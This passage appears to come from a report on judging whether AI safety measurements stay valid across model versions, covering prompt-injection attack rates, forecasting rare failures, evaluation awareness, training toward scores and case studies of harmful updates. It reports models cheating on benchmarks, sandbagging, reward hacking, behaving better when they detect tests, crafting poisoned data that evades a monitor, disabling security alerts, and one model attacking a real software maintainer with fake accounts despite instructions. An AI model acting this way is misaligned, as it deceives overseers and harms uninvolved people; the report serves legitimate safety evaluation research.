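A measured rate also depends on test conditions, including the prompt. In *BAITBENCH*, telling agents to pay attention to the validity of their results lowered the cheating rate by only about 6 percentage points, from a base of more than 50%. Reflection AI measured how often Beam obeyed malicious instructions hidden in the emails or web pages it read, an attack known as *indirect prompt injection*. Adding a short policy to the developer's instructions had a proportionally much larger effect, cutting the attack's success rate from 3.1% to 0.3% on one test and from 3.6% to zero on another.

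Reflection AI warns that this zero means only that no attack succeeded in the test. With 560 attacked runs, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the attack success rate at about 0.5%. But the real uncertainty is larger because those runs came from just 60 user tasks and used a single fixed attack message.

Sampling settings affect test results because a language model picks its words partly at random, and a setting called *temperature* controls how much. At temperature zero the model almost always gives its most likely reply, so a harmful reply with a 1% chance would probably never appear in the test, although users at a higher temperature would sometimes receive it. The effects of changes to the serving software can be harder to assess. Reflection AI found that the full-precision Beam refused 88.9% of harmful requests, while two compressed versions refused 89.7% and 88.5%. With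 a little over 1,000 conversations containing such requests, the margin of error is about two percentage points, so these differences could easily be chance.

The choice of which runs to count can change a result substantially. In *BAITBENCH*, Kimi K2.5 appeared to cheat least, in 20.8% of runs, but 99 of its 178 runs had produced no experimental results. Among the runs in which it attempted the task, it cheated in 46.8%.

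The *attack success rate*, a common indicator for safeguards, depends heavily on how many attempts testers make. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker would have a 14% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts and an 87% chance in 200. Real attempts are not independent, but their success rate also rises sharply with repetition. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* describes a 2025 competition in which a single query made the tested agents break their rules in 20% to 60% of cases, depending on the agent. After ten queries, almost every attack had succeeded.

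Scores on the same tracker can mean different things. Gray Swan reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against chemical misuse broke in 1.4% of cases, with one attempt per case. iAfrica reports a prompt injection score of 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon, counting any success within 15 attacks. Astra's figure is smaller, but a 1.4% chance per attempt would become 19% over 15 independent attempts. The tests also involve different kinds of attack, so the scores don't show which model is safer.

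In tests of Beam, Gray Swan's automated attacker made up to 200 attempts on each scenario. Reflection AI reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which at least one did. In the cyber tests, few attempts succeeded, but most scenarios had at least one success. The share of attempts suits a claim about how often harm occurs, while the share of scenarios suits a claim that determined attackers cannot get through. Reflection AI adds that comparisons between models are unreliable because the prompt-injection attacker was trained against Claude models.

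Cheating benchmarks differ just as much. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1% on Gray Swan's test but 11% on CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Both scores may be correct for their own tasks. To check whether a new version is worse, a developer should rerun both versions with the same prompts, settings, attacker and grader, since an old score may reflect conditions that no longer apply. Even a precise result under identical conditions does not guarantee that the test resembles real use, particularly if evaluation awareness makes the model behave better in tests.

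### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A developer may test a model on 1,000 requests and then release it to users who send billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict failures at the larger scale from tests at the smaller one. It starts with a request's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability is more informative than a refusal, because a request that a model refuses every time in a test may still have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000.

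Most of the risk lies in the few requests with the highest probabilities. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probability grows in a regular way with the number of requests. They convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and take the ten highest scores in the test. They fit a straight line relating those scores to the logarithm of the number of requests, and extend it to the scale of the release.

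An invented example shows how fast the risk can grow with the number of requests. Suppose the worst of 100 requests has a one in 100 million (10⁻⁸) chance of causing a failure, and the worst of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The exponent has halved with a tenfold increase in requests. If this pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 requests will have a one in 100 chance, and the worst of 100,000 will have about a one in 10 chance. The developer would probably have seen no failure in the first 1,000 replies.

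To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model generate 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100, 500 or 1,000 requests to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and the base models they were trained from. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Forecasts that are too low make a model look safer than it is. This happened in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

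The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, which is much worse than one would expect from the 72%, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. Each forecast rests on only ten requests, and a slightly different sample can change the slope of the line. The method also assumes that users will send the same kinds of request as the testers did, and that attackers do not adapt when the model refuses. In most experiments, the researchers measured the probability of a particular harmful sentence or keyword, which takes little computation but may miss harmful replies that are worded differently. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a different sampling method that searches a model's internal activations for rare events, and suggests using the resulting estimates as inputs to such forecasts.

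A tenfold error is far too large for claim C, where a doubling uses up the whole safety margin. Forecasts are more useful for a claim that no request in some class will elicit dangerous instructions, because a test that finds no failures is weak evidence about the worst request among millions. A developer could recompute the forecast for every new version and start a larger test whenever the predicted worst case rose sharply.

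## Whether an indicator reflects the risk it stands for

More runs reduce an indicator's random error, and a better grader reduces its instrument error, but a precise indicator can still measure the wrong thing. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures what its users want to know, such as how often an agent will overstep its permissions once customers are using it.

### From a score to a claim

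Suppose that the 10 unauthorised actions in 10,000 tasks that support claim C came from tests before version 1's release. To conclude that the rate in real use is at most 0.2%, the developer has to assume four things:

- the test tasks resemble the tasks that users bring;
- the model behaves the same way in tests as in use;
- the score gets worse when harm becomes more likely;
- nobody has trained the model towards the score, or chosen it for scoring well.

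These assumptions are never exactly true. A comparison between versions can still be valid if each assumption fails to the same degree for both. If one holds less well for the new version than for the old, the measured rate can change while the real rate stays the same.

### Test tasks and real tasks

Developers often choose test prompts because they are difficult or have made a model misbehave before. Such prompts are good for finding failures but give poor estimates of how often users will encounter them. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, built tests from OpenAI's real traffic instead. They took users' conversations with an existing model, removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user's message, and had a newer model write the next reply. An AI grader counted misbehaviour in these replies to forecast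 how often it would occur after release. Once the newer model was released, the researchers checked each forecast by having the same grader count misbehaviour in real traffic.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. For comparison, the researchers used a set of prompts that had previously led models to produce forbidden content. In 13 cases, the real rate of a kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, while the difficult prompts did so in 7, little better than chance.

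The simulation was less good at predicting the rates themselves. For GPT-5.4, it was no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, although it usually did better where the rate changed substantially. Its worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the test software and the production software. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the production software, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, which is still more than claim C's safety margin allows.

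Agents are harder to simulate because their tools read and change files, databases and websites. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to predict, so Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses. They then showed a third model pairs of real and simulated runs and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time at first. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator had access to the original conversation, the matching code and records of earlier tool responses.

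Old conversations may not elicit failures that depend on a new tool or a new kind of user. OpenAI also states that the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Outside testers have the added problem of lacking the private traffic. When Williams and colleagues instead used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. OpenAI found that predictions from WildChat were worst where current use differs most from those conversations, particularly for technical and agentic misbehaviour.

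### Behaviour under test

Realistic tasks are not enough if the model can still tell that someone is testing it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) encountered this problem while investigating a test that had gone wrong. In July 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in a simulated network. The model instead tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that no real-world harm resulted.

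*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined why the model attacked. The researchers restarted the exercise from a summary of the model's work just before the attack, with a simulator in place of the internet. They edited the summary to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 kept attacking, even though it increasingly often answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. In a further experiment, the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, and the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

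Six of the seven models in this comparison frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The exception, the newer Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. However, Järviniemi and colleagues think its improvement may be partly due to evaluation awareness. Opus 5.5 reasoned more often that someone might be evaluating its alignment, and models that reason this way generally do not attack. The researchers also built 100 new simulated scenarios, in which more recent Anthropic models again showed more evaluation awareness. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the replay of the incident because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

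In Anthropic's own replay, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness explains why newer models behaved better.

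Attack rates alone cannot settle the matter. If a model recognises a share *a* of its test runs as tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is

measured rate = a × (rate when it recognises the test) + (1 − a) × (rate when it does not)

The table gives invented figures for a model that never attacks when it recognises a test.

| Version | Runs it recognises as tests | Attack rate in the other runs | Measured attack rate |
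|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 25% | 40% | 30% |
| New, with better training | 25% | 13.3% | 10% |
| New, with more awareness | 75% | 40% | 10% |

Both new versions appear to have cut attacks by two-thirds. If real tasks never look like tests, the better-trained version is safer in use, but the version that is better at recognizing tests is as dangerous as before.

A developer can correct for this by counting only the runs in which the model did not mention a test in its reasoning, provided the model always mentions its suspicions. In 100 runs of the more aware version, the model would be unaware of the test in 25 and would attack in 10 of those, a true rate of 40%. If it also suspected a test in another 25 runs without saying so, the developer would find 10 attacks in 50 apparently unaware runs and measure a rate of 20%.

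A fall in stated awareness is therefore hard to interpret. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a preliminary version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may suspect tests less often, or only mention its suspicions less often.

### When awareness changes the score, and in which direction

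A small experiment with two Claude models shows how much awareness of being tested can distort a comparison between versions. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the models a task with a planted opportunity to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with a sentence stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheating without the sentence | Cheating with the sentence |
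|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Compared with its predecessor, the newer model cheated about 40% less often without the sentence and 87% less often with it. The result comes from one kind of task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. But it suggests that a developer who tests both versions in an obviously artificial setting could greatly overstate the improvement.

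Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in an OpenAI safety test and in similar situations in real use. The test measured whether an agent respects warnings it comes across while working. All six models respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Mentions of being evaluated appeared in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

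The model's guess about the purpose of the test mattered most. The model succeeded in 61.3% of the runs in which it correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings. When it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in its material, it succeeded in only 22.8%, perhaps because it mistook the warning for one of them. These figures show only an association, but Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment, in which telling the models that they were being evaluated made no significant difference to their success rate. Telling them the right purpose raised the rate substantially, and telling them a wrong one lowered it.

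A new version could therefore score better merely by guessing the purpose more accurately. At the rates above, a model that guesses correctly in 40% of runs and wrongly in the rest would succeed in about 38% of runs. A new version that guesses correctly in 70% of runs would succeed in about 50%, with no change in its behaviour at work. The study covered only six models and matched test cases to real cases approximately, but it rules out a simple correction that always assumes tests make the model look better than it is.

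On 3 December 2026 OpenAI published a broader account of its alignment tests, *How we measure alignment*. According to Infobae, the company has found that each generation of its models is better at detecting tests. More capable models are quicker to notice artificial data, inconsistent responses from tools, and obstacles that seem deliberately placed. A test that was realistic for one generation may therefore look artificial to the next. Rerunning an old test on both versions is the right way to avoid differences in settings and graders, but it does not solve this problem.

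GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but showed more signs of evaluation awareness, according to the OpenAI system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. thezvi concludes from the similar scores that OpenAI is losing ground. That would follow if evaluation awareness always improved scores, but the study of warnings shows that it can also lower them. The similar scores are therefore weak evidence that the two models are equally safe.

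### Measuring and reducing awareness

Tests built from real traffic are the most promising way to reduce the effect of a model's awareness that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own runs as tests or real use. It classified at least 98.9% of runs from every group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of simulated ones. GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned about being in an alignment test in 26.8% of runs in tests for scheming, but in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones.

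These are good results for chat with a model that is now about a year old. They may not carry over to newer agents because, according to Infobae, OpenAI warns that a model may notice inconsistent tool responses even in a simulation that started from a real conversation. Anthropic also bases some test scenarios on real internal transcripts, but according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, it considers it possible that its models recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

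Researchers can also intervene in the model itself. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that removing evaluation awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding it reduced such behaviour. Anthropic similarly suppressed internal activity associated with being tested in Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, this cut stated awareness from about 80% to between 0% and 40%, while the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. These results show that a score of zero can depend on the model's awareness of being tested. They do not give the true rate of misaligned behaviour in use, because the intervention may alter more than awareness and nobody will release the altered model.

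Hsu and Arnesen say that OpenAI has begun to directly track the gap between tests and real use. The developer can use this gap to correct test results for a released version, but it is only a rough guide for a new version, which may recognise different features of the test. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an outside check that began in November 2026. Transluce staff will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

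### Whether the score tracks the harm

Even if a model behaves naturally on realistic tasks, its score may depend on something other than the harm the indicator stands for. In 2024, *Safetywashing*, by Ren, Basart and colleagues, found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with models' general capabilities and with the computing power used to train them. A developer could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. In 2025, *Measuring what Matters*, by Bean, Kearns and colleagues, reported a review by 29 experts of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. The review found frequent weaknesses in how the benchmarks defined what they were meant to measure, chose their tasks and scored the results.

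If a safety test's scores correlate with capability, they are weaker evidence about a particular harm, because a rise in the score could come from better reading comprehension while the model's tendency to do harm stays the same. The test can still be useful, since a more capable model may be better at recognising a dangerous request.

Capability tests have a similar weakness. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds the answer to a hacking exercise in a carelessly placed file scores the same as one that breaks in. When used to assess an inability claim, that score overstates the model's hacking skill, although the model's search for shortcuts is itself a worrying sign about its behaviour.

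Some harms have no score because nobody thought to test for them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when the company gave some staff a model trained for long tasks, it saw new kinds of failure that its pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, improved the model and its monitoring, and restored limited access. Infobae recounts another internal case, in which a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack and the agent switched off security alerts because it took the instruction to cover them too. That behavior might have passed a test of whether agents obey instructions.

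The forecasts of Williams and colleagues are an unusually direct check on whether a test predicts real use. Across 60 comparisons, the predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. However, the same kind of AI grader produced both sets of rates. If it misses a type of deception in the test, it will probably miss it in real traffic too, and the forecast will still look accurate. The correlation is therefore good evidence that the test resembles real use, but much weaker evidence that the grader's categories capture the harm.

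### Training towards the score

An indicator can stop reflecting the risk it stands for even if nobody intends to cheat. The simplest cause is *contamination*, where test questions get into the training data. Suppose half of the 1,000 harmful requests behind claim B leak, and version 2 learns to refuse all of those. If 3% of the remaining 500 get through, the indicator shows 15 failures, which is within its limit of 20. Claim B remains true because it is only about the fixed set. But attackers also use other requests, and about 30 in every 1,000 new ones would get through. A developer can detect contamination by writing a fresh set of requests to the same specification and comparing the two results.

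Choosing between models has a similar effect. Suppose a developer trains ten candidates for version 2, each of which takes an unauthorised action on 0.1% of tasks. The developer tests each candidate on 10,000 tasks and releases the one with the fewest failures. Each candidate should have about 10 failures, but the best of the ten will on average have between 5 and 6, so it will look almost twice as safe as it is. The developer can remove this bias by testing the chosen model again on new tasks and using only those results in the safety case.

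Training can also teach a model to look for a grader. Hobbhahn describes models that search for files with names like "grader.py" during tests and reason about what the grader will reward. In Hobbhahn's figures, evaluation awareness rose from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results. Such a model could perform well on every test that has a recognisable grader and behave differently without one.

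Fable 5.2 may have the same problem. peralice tested it on a set of tasks with planted temptations to cheat and found almost no cheating in most of them, while Opus 5.5 cheated about three times as often on average across the set. But Fable 5.2 did cheat on an ordinary programming task that happened to have an exploitable flaw. This may be because its training had made it better at recognising planted temptations, though one task cannot establish that.

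A test has reached *saturation* when every version scores close to zero or 100%. Replacing the test restores the ability to detect a change, but the new results cannot be compared directly with the earlier ones. If the developer still has the old version of the model, it can run that version on the new test to link the two sets of results.

Developers can still reasonably train against failures they find. OpenAI's response to its long-running model was sensible, and a model that learns not to repeat a real failure may well be safer. But once developers have used a test in training, success on it mainly shows that the training worked on those cases. To show that the improvement generalises, they need cases that they kept out of training and did not use to choose between models.

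### How far to believe a change between versions

The four assumptions fail in different ways for different kinds of indicator, so a change in some indicators deserves more trust than the same change in others.

| Indicator | A change is most believable when | It may mislead when |
|---|---|---|
| Capability test | The score rises and the transcripts show honest solutions | The score falls, because the model may be holding back |
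| Safeguard test | New attacks fail as well as old ones | The developer has tuned the safeguard on the test attacks |
| Behaviour test | The model misbehaves more, with no sign that it misunderstood the test | It misbehaves less while its awareness rises |
| Interpretability measure | Researchers have validated it again on the new weights | They have carried it over from the old weights |
| Count of incidents in use | Both versions serve similar users over the same period | Usage, monitoring or reporting has changed |

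*Sandbagging* means deliberately underperforming on a capability test. According to Business Standard, Anthropic's 2026 risk report acknowledges that a model might do this on its own initiative or because a person told it to. A high score on a difficult biology test is therefore stronger evidence of ability than a low score is of inability. thezvi notes that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol scored slightly lower than their predecessors on some biology tests. A developer claiming that a model lacks an ability should not widen the claim's safety margin because of such a drop.

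A model's awareness that it is being tested affects safeguard tests less when a separate classifier screens requests, because the classifier does not usually reason about why someone sent a request. It affects tests of the model's own refusals more. Before releasing GPT-6.2, OpenAI found that its models had become easier to jailbreak and adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. If an indicator recovers after such an adjustment, the recovery is convincing only if testers also try attacks that were not used to make the adjustment.

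Bad results from behaviour tests are usually more credible than good ones. In tests that AISI described in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview actively continued an attempt at sabotage in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for the older Claude Opus 4.6 and none for Opus 4.7. If models tend to suppress such behaviour when they are aware of being tested, that could help explain Opus 4.7's result but not Mythos Preview's. AISI advises caution about all these results because this awareness is increasing and the tests have limited coverage. After the July incident, in which Mythos 5 called real people simulated and attacked them, Järviniemi and colleagues recommended treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model says that it is in a simulation.

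Interpretability measures, which are computed from a model's internal activity, could in principle reveal awareness that the model does not mention. But a pattern that corresponds to suspicion in one version may correspond to something else after further training. Until researchers show that the measure predicts behaviour in the new version, a change in it could mean that the model's awareness has changed or only that the measure no longer measures it accurately.

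Incident counts come from real use, so they avoid most of the problem of whether test conditions resemble it, but they are still unstable. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more within a single release than between releases, although changes to system prompts during a release may account for some of this. If version 2 replaces version 1 in June and incidents fall by a third in July, the new model may be safer, or usage may have changed because students are on holiday.

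## Which changes to an AI system alter its safety

Developers tend to test major new models most thoroughly for safety and check other changes more lightly. This is reasonable if small changes have small effects on safety. The table sorts changes by the part of the system they affect. The first five classes match the five parts of a version, counting memory as a tool. In the last class, something around the version changes while the version itself stays the same.

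| Class | Examples | Why a developer might skip a full test |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Further training on code; a new reward for helpful answers | The training has no obvious connection with safety |
| System prompt | A line asking for shorter replies | The edit is one sentence long and easy to undo |
| Tools and memory | A web browser; notes kept from earlier conversations | The model itself is the same |
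| Safeguards | A retrained classifier; a new rule on what to block | The change fixes a complaint from users |
| Compression and serving software | Weights stored less precisely; a new way to share traffic among servers | Engineers expect the same answers as before |
| The world | A new method of attack; a rival's release | The developer changed nothing |

Most of the cases below became public because something went wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often changes cause harm. They do show how large an effect a small change can have.

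### Weights: the GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o that was *sycophantic*, meaning that it gave answers that pleased people even when those answers were bad for them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company considers this a possible safety problem, particularly for mental health.

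OpenAI had expected a fairly subtle update. It combined several adjustments, including changes to the use of feedback and memory, that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward during reinforcement learning based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the week of the rollback, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

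The new version generally scored well on OpenAI's standard tests, including tests of behaviour. In an A/B test, which compares a small group's reactions with those of people on the old version, users seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but their concerns were about tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update.

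No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, has a section against sycophancy. In safety-case terms, OpenAI had a claim but no indicator to check it. The A/B test could not serve as one because it counted thumbs-ups, as the new reward did, and a model trained to win approval will probably do well on such a test.

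A suitable indicator would have required only a small test. If testers had written prompts in which a user proposes a bad plan, and the old version endorsed 10% of the plans, about 200 independent prompts per version would have given an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 20%.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday the problem was clear. That night the company edited the system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Users had three versions in less than a week, and OpenAI must have had little time to test the second, which combined the new weights with an emergency prompt.

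OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block launches over bad behaviour even when the only evidence is qualitative. The promise could matter more than the tests, since testers can sense a problem that nobody has thought to measure. It will probably also hold back some good updates, but it is hard to judge how many because OpenAI's account does not give the number of earlier versions that felt off to testers and turned out to be fine.

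### Narrow training with broad effects

The GPT-4o update went wrong in roughly the area that OpenAI was trying to change. Training can also alter behaviour that has no apparent connection with the training data. Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further, on examples that contained only insecure code. The model then began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming (described in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). Researchers call this effect *emergent misalignment*. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues produced it in other conditions, including reinforcement learning on reasoning models (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2026).

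According to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025), a monthly digest of research, models in earlier experiments gave misaligned answers 6% of the time and coherent ones only 67% of the time. Researchers who instead trained models on bad advice about health, finance or extreme sports reached 40% misaligned and 99% coherent answers. They also found that the misalignment emerged rapidly at one stage of training, which suggests that a little more training can change a model a lot. The rates depend heavily on the data, the model and the training method, so a developer cannot use them to predict the effect of its own update.

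*Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises two explanations for why a model trained to misbehave on a narrow task can become broadly misaligned. Wang and colleagues found internal features resembling a "misaligned persona", whose activity predicts broad misalignment and can be used to control it. Other researchers argue that broad misalignment is more stable and fits the training data better than misbehaving only on the narrow task.

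*Reward hacking*, in which a model learns to get high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring, is a more realistic danger than training on insecure code, which few developers would do deliberately. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025) reports in its November issue that reward hacking during a developer's normal reinforcement learning can lead to broad misalignment, including attempts at sabotage. Version 2 of the hypothetical assistant had further training on programming, where scoring flaws are common enough that the developer should not assume claim C still holds.

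Developers can reduce emergent misalignment, for instance by mixing in ordinary training data. However, *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) notes that several such remedies work on the standard test, but the misalignment returns when prompts resemble the original training. The developer of version 2 should therefore look for unsafe behaviour in programming tasks as well as in general conversation.

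Inspecting new training data is useful but cannot replace testing the model. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had Claude write training examples that would misalign a small experimental model without alerting a monitor much like Anthropic's production monitors. Claude succeeded when it could practise against the monitor and had enough attempts. The experiment was deliberately one-sided, and monitoring is only one of Anthropic's defences, so the result does not show that such data often gets through by accident.

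Removing suspicious examples from the training data may not help either. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied unwanted traits that Gemini had picked up in fine-tuning, such as confusion about the date. For some small sets of prompts, they found that having a different model write the training answers removed a trait but deleting the prompts did not. A developer's record of deleted examples would therefore be weak evidence that the model has lost a trait.

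Data sets can also interact. In *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), poisoned data that had little effect by itself created a hidden behaviour once the researchers added clean data. In one case, the share of misaligned answers rose from 6.7% to 15.7% under a particular system prompt but did not change under a normal prompt. The models were small, but the result shows that testing each data set separately can miss a hidden behaviour, as can testing the combined model only under its normal prompt.

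### A few lines of system prompt

On the night of 7 July 2025, xAI updated some of the code behind Grok, its chatbot on the social network X, and accidentally restored instructions it had stopped using. Grok began posting antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, sometimes unprompted. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot.

To find the cause, xAI ran *ablations*, removing parts of the instructions to see how the replies changed. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the lines that xAI blamed. One described Grok as unafraid to offend people who are politically correct. Others were instructions to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. None mentions Jews or Hitler, and the instructions about tone look like ordinary style advice. In a thread full of hate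 speech, though, reflecting the tone meant adding more hate speech, which tests on polite posts would probably have missed.

xAI had already had trouble with its prompt earlier that year, when Grok brought up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations. The company attributed that to an employee's unauthorised edit and introduced controls on who could change the prompt, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations*. In July the instructions arrived through a code update, which a control on prompt edits might not catch. Comparing the full text that reaches the model with the text that the developer approved would be a more reliable check.

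The prompt may not have been the only cause. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler* (2025) quotes Musk as saying he had spent hours trying to fix the problem with the system prompt, but the underlying model had taken in too much "garbage". The same three lines might have done less damage with another model. If so, a prompt that was safe with the old weights needs retesting when the weights change.

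Developers can test a prompt change for weeks and still miss some of its effects. In April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to the prompt of Claude Code, its programming agent, to write at most 25 words between tool calls and usually at most 100 in its final answer. Internal tests had shown no decline, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. After users complained, the company ran ablations with a broader set of tests, found a 3% drop on one of them, and removed the instruction four days after releasing it.

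The drop was in coding quality, but a small drop in a safety score would be just as hard to detect. Detecting a drop from 70% to 67% with 80% power would take about 3,800 tasks per version if each version were tested on a separate sample. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

### Tools and memory

The damage an agent can do depends on which systems it can access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests. A misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet, but its instructions still said that it was in a simulation without internet access.

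The incidents were also hard to find afterwards. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three. It found the fourth, from January 2026, only in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious. It would have been far easier to check, before each test, whether the system could reach a public internet address. That check does not depend on the model's behaviour, so evaluation awareness cannot distort it.

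A change to memory caused another of the faults in Claude Code. On 26 March 2026, Anthropic began deleting the model's old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. It meant to do this once, when the user returned, but a bug repeated the deletion on every turn. Claude kept working but increasingly lost track of why it had chosen its earlier actions. The change had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test, and Anthropic did not fix the bug until 10 April.

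Anthropic reports forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices, but no safety failures. The same bug could still matter for a claim such as C. If an agent works out that a folder is off limits and then loses that reasoning, it may open the folder later. Tests with only short, uninterrupted tasks would never trigger the bug.

### Safeguards

Changing a safeguard so that it blocks fewer harmless requests can also weaken it. Fable 5's classifiers originally blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules on what the biology classifier should block and retrained it, which cut these diversions by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic verified that the new classifier would still generally catch harmful and dual-use requests, but it gave no figure for how many harmful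 requests the classifier misses, and any claim about the safeguard's effectiveness depends on that figure.

A developer can also reduce false alarms by narrowing its definition of harmful requests. Anthropic reports that the cyber safeguards on Fable 5.1 flag 60% fewer harmless requests than before, partly because users may now ask the model to find software vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them. Such a change can distort a safety indicator. Suppose 6 of the 10 harmful requests that got past version 1's safeguards asked the model to find vulnerabilities. If the developer decided to allow those requests, the number of failures would fall from 10 to 4, even though the safeguards blocked nothing more. To compare the versions fairly, the developer would have to apply the same definition of harm to both.

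### Serving software and compression

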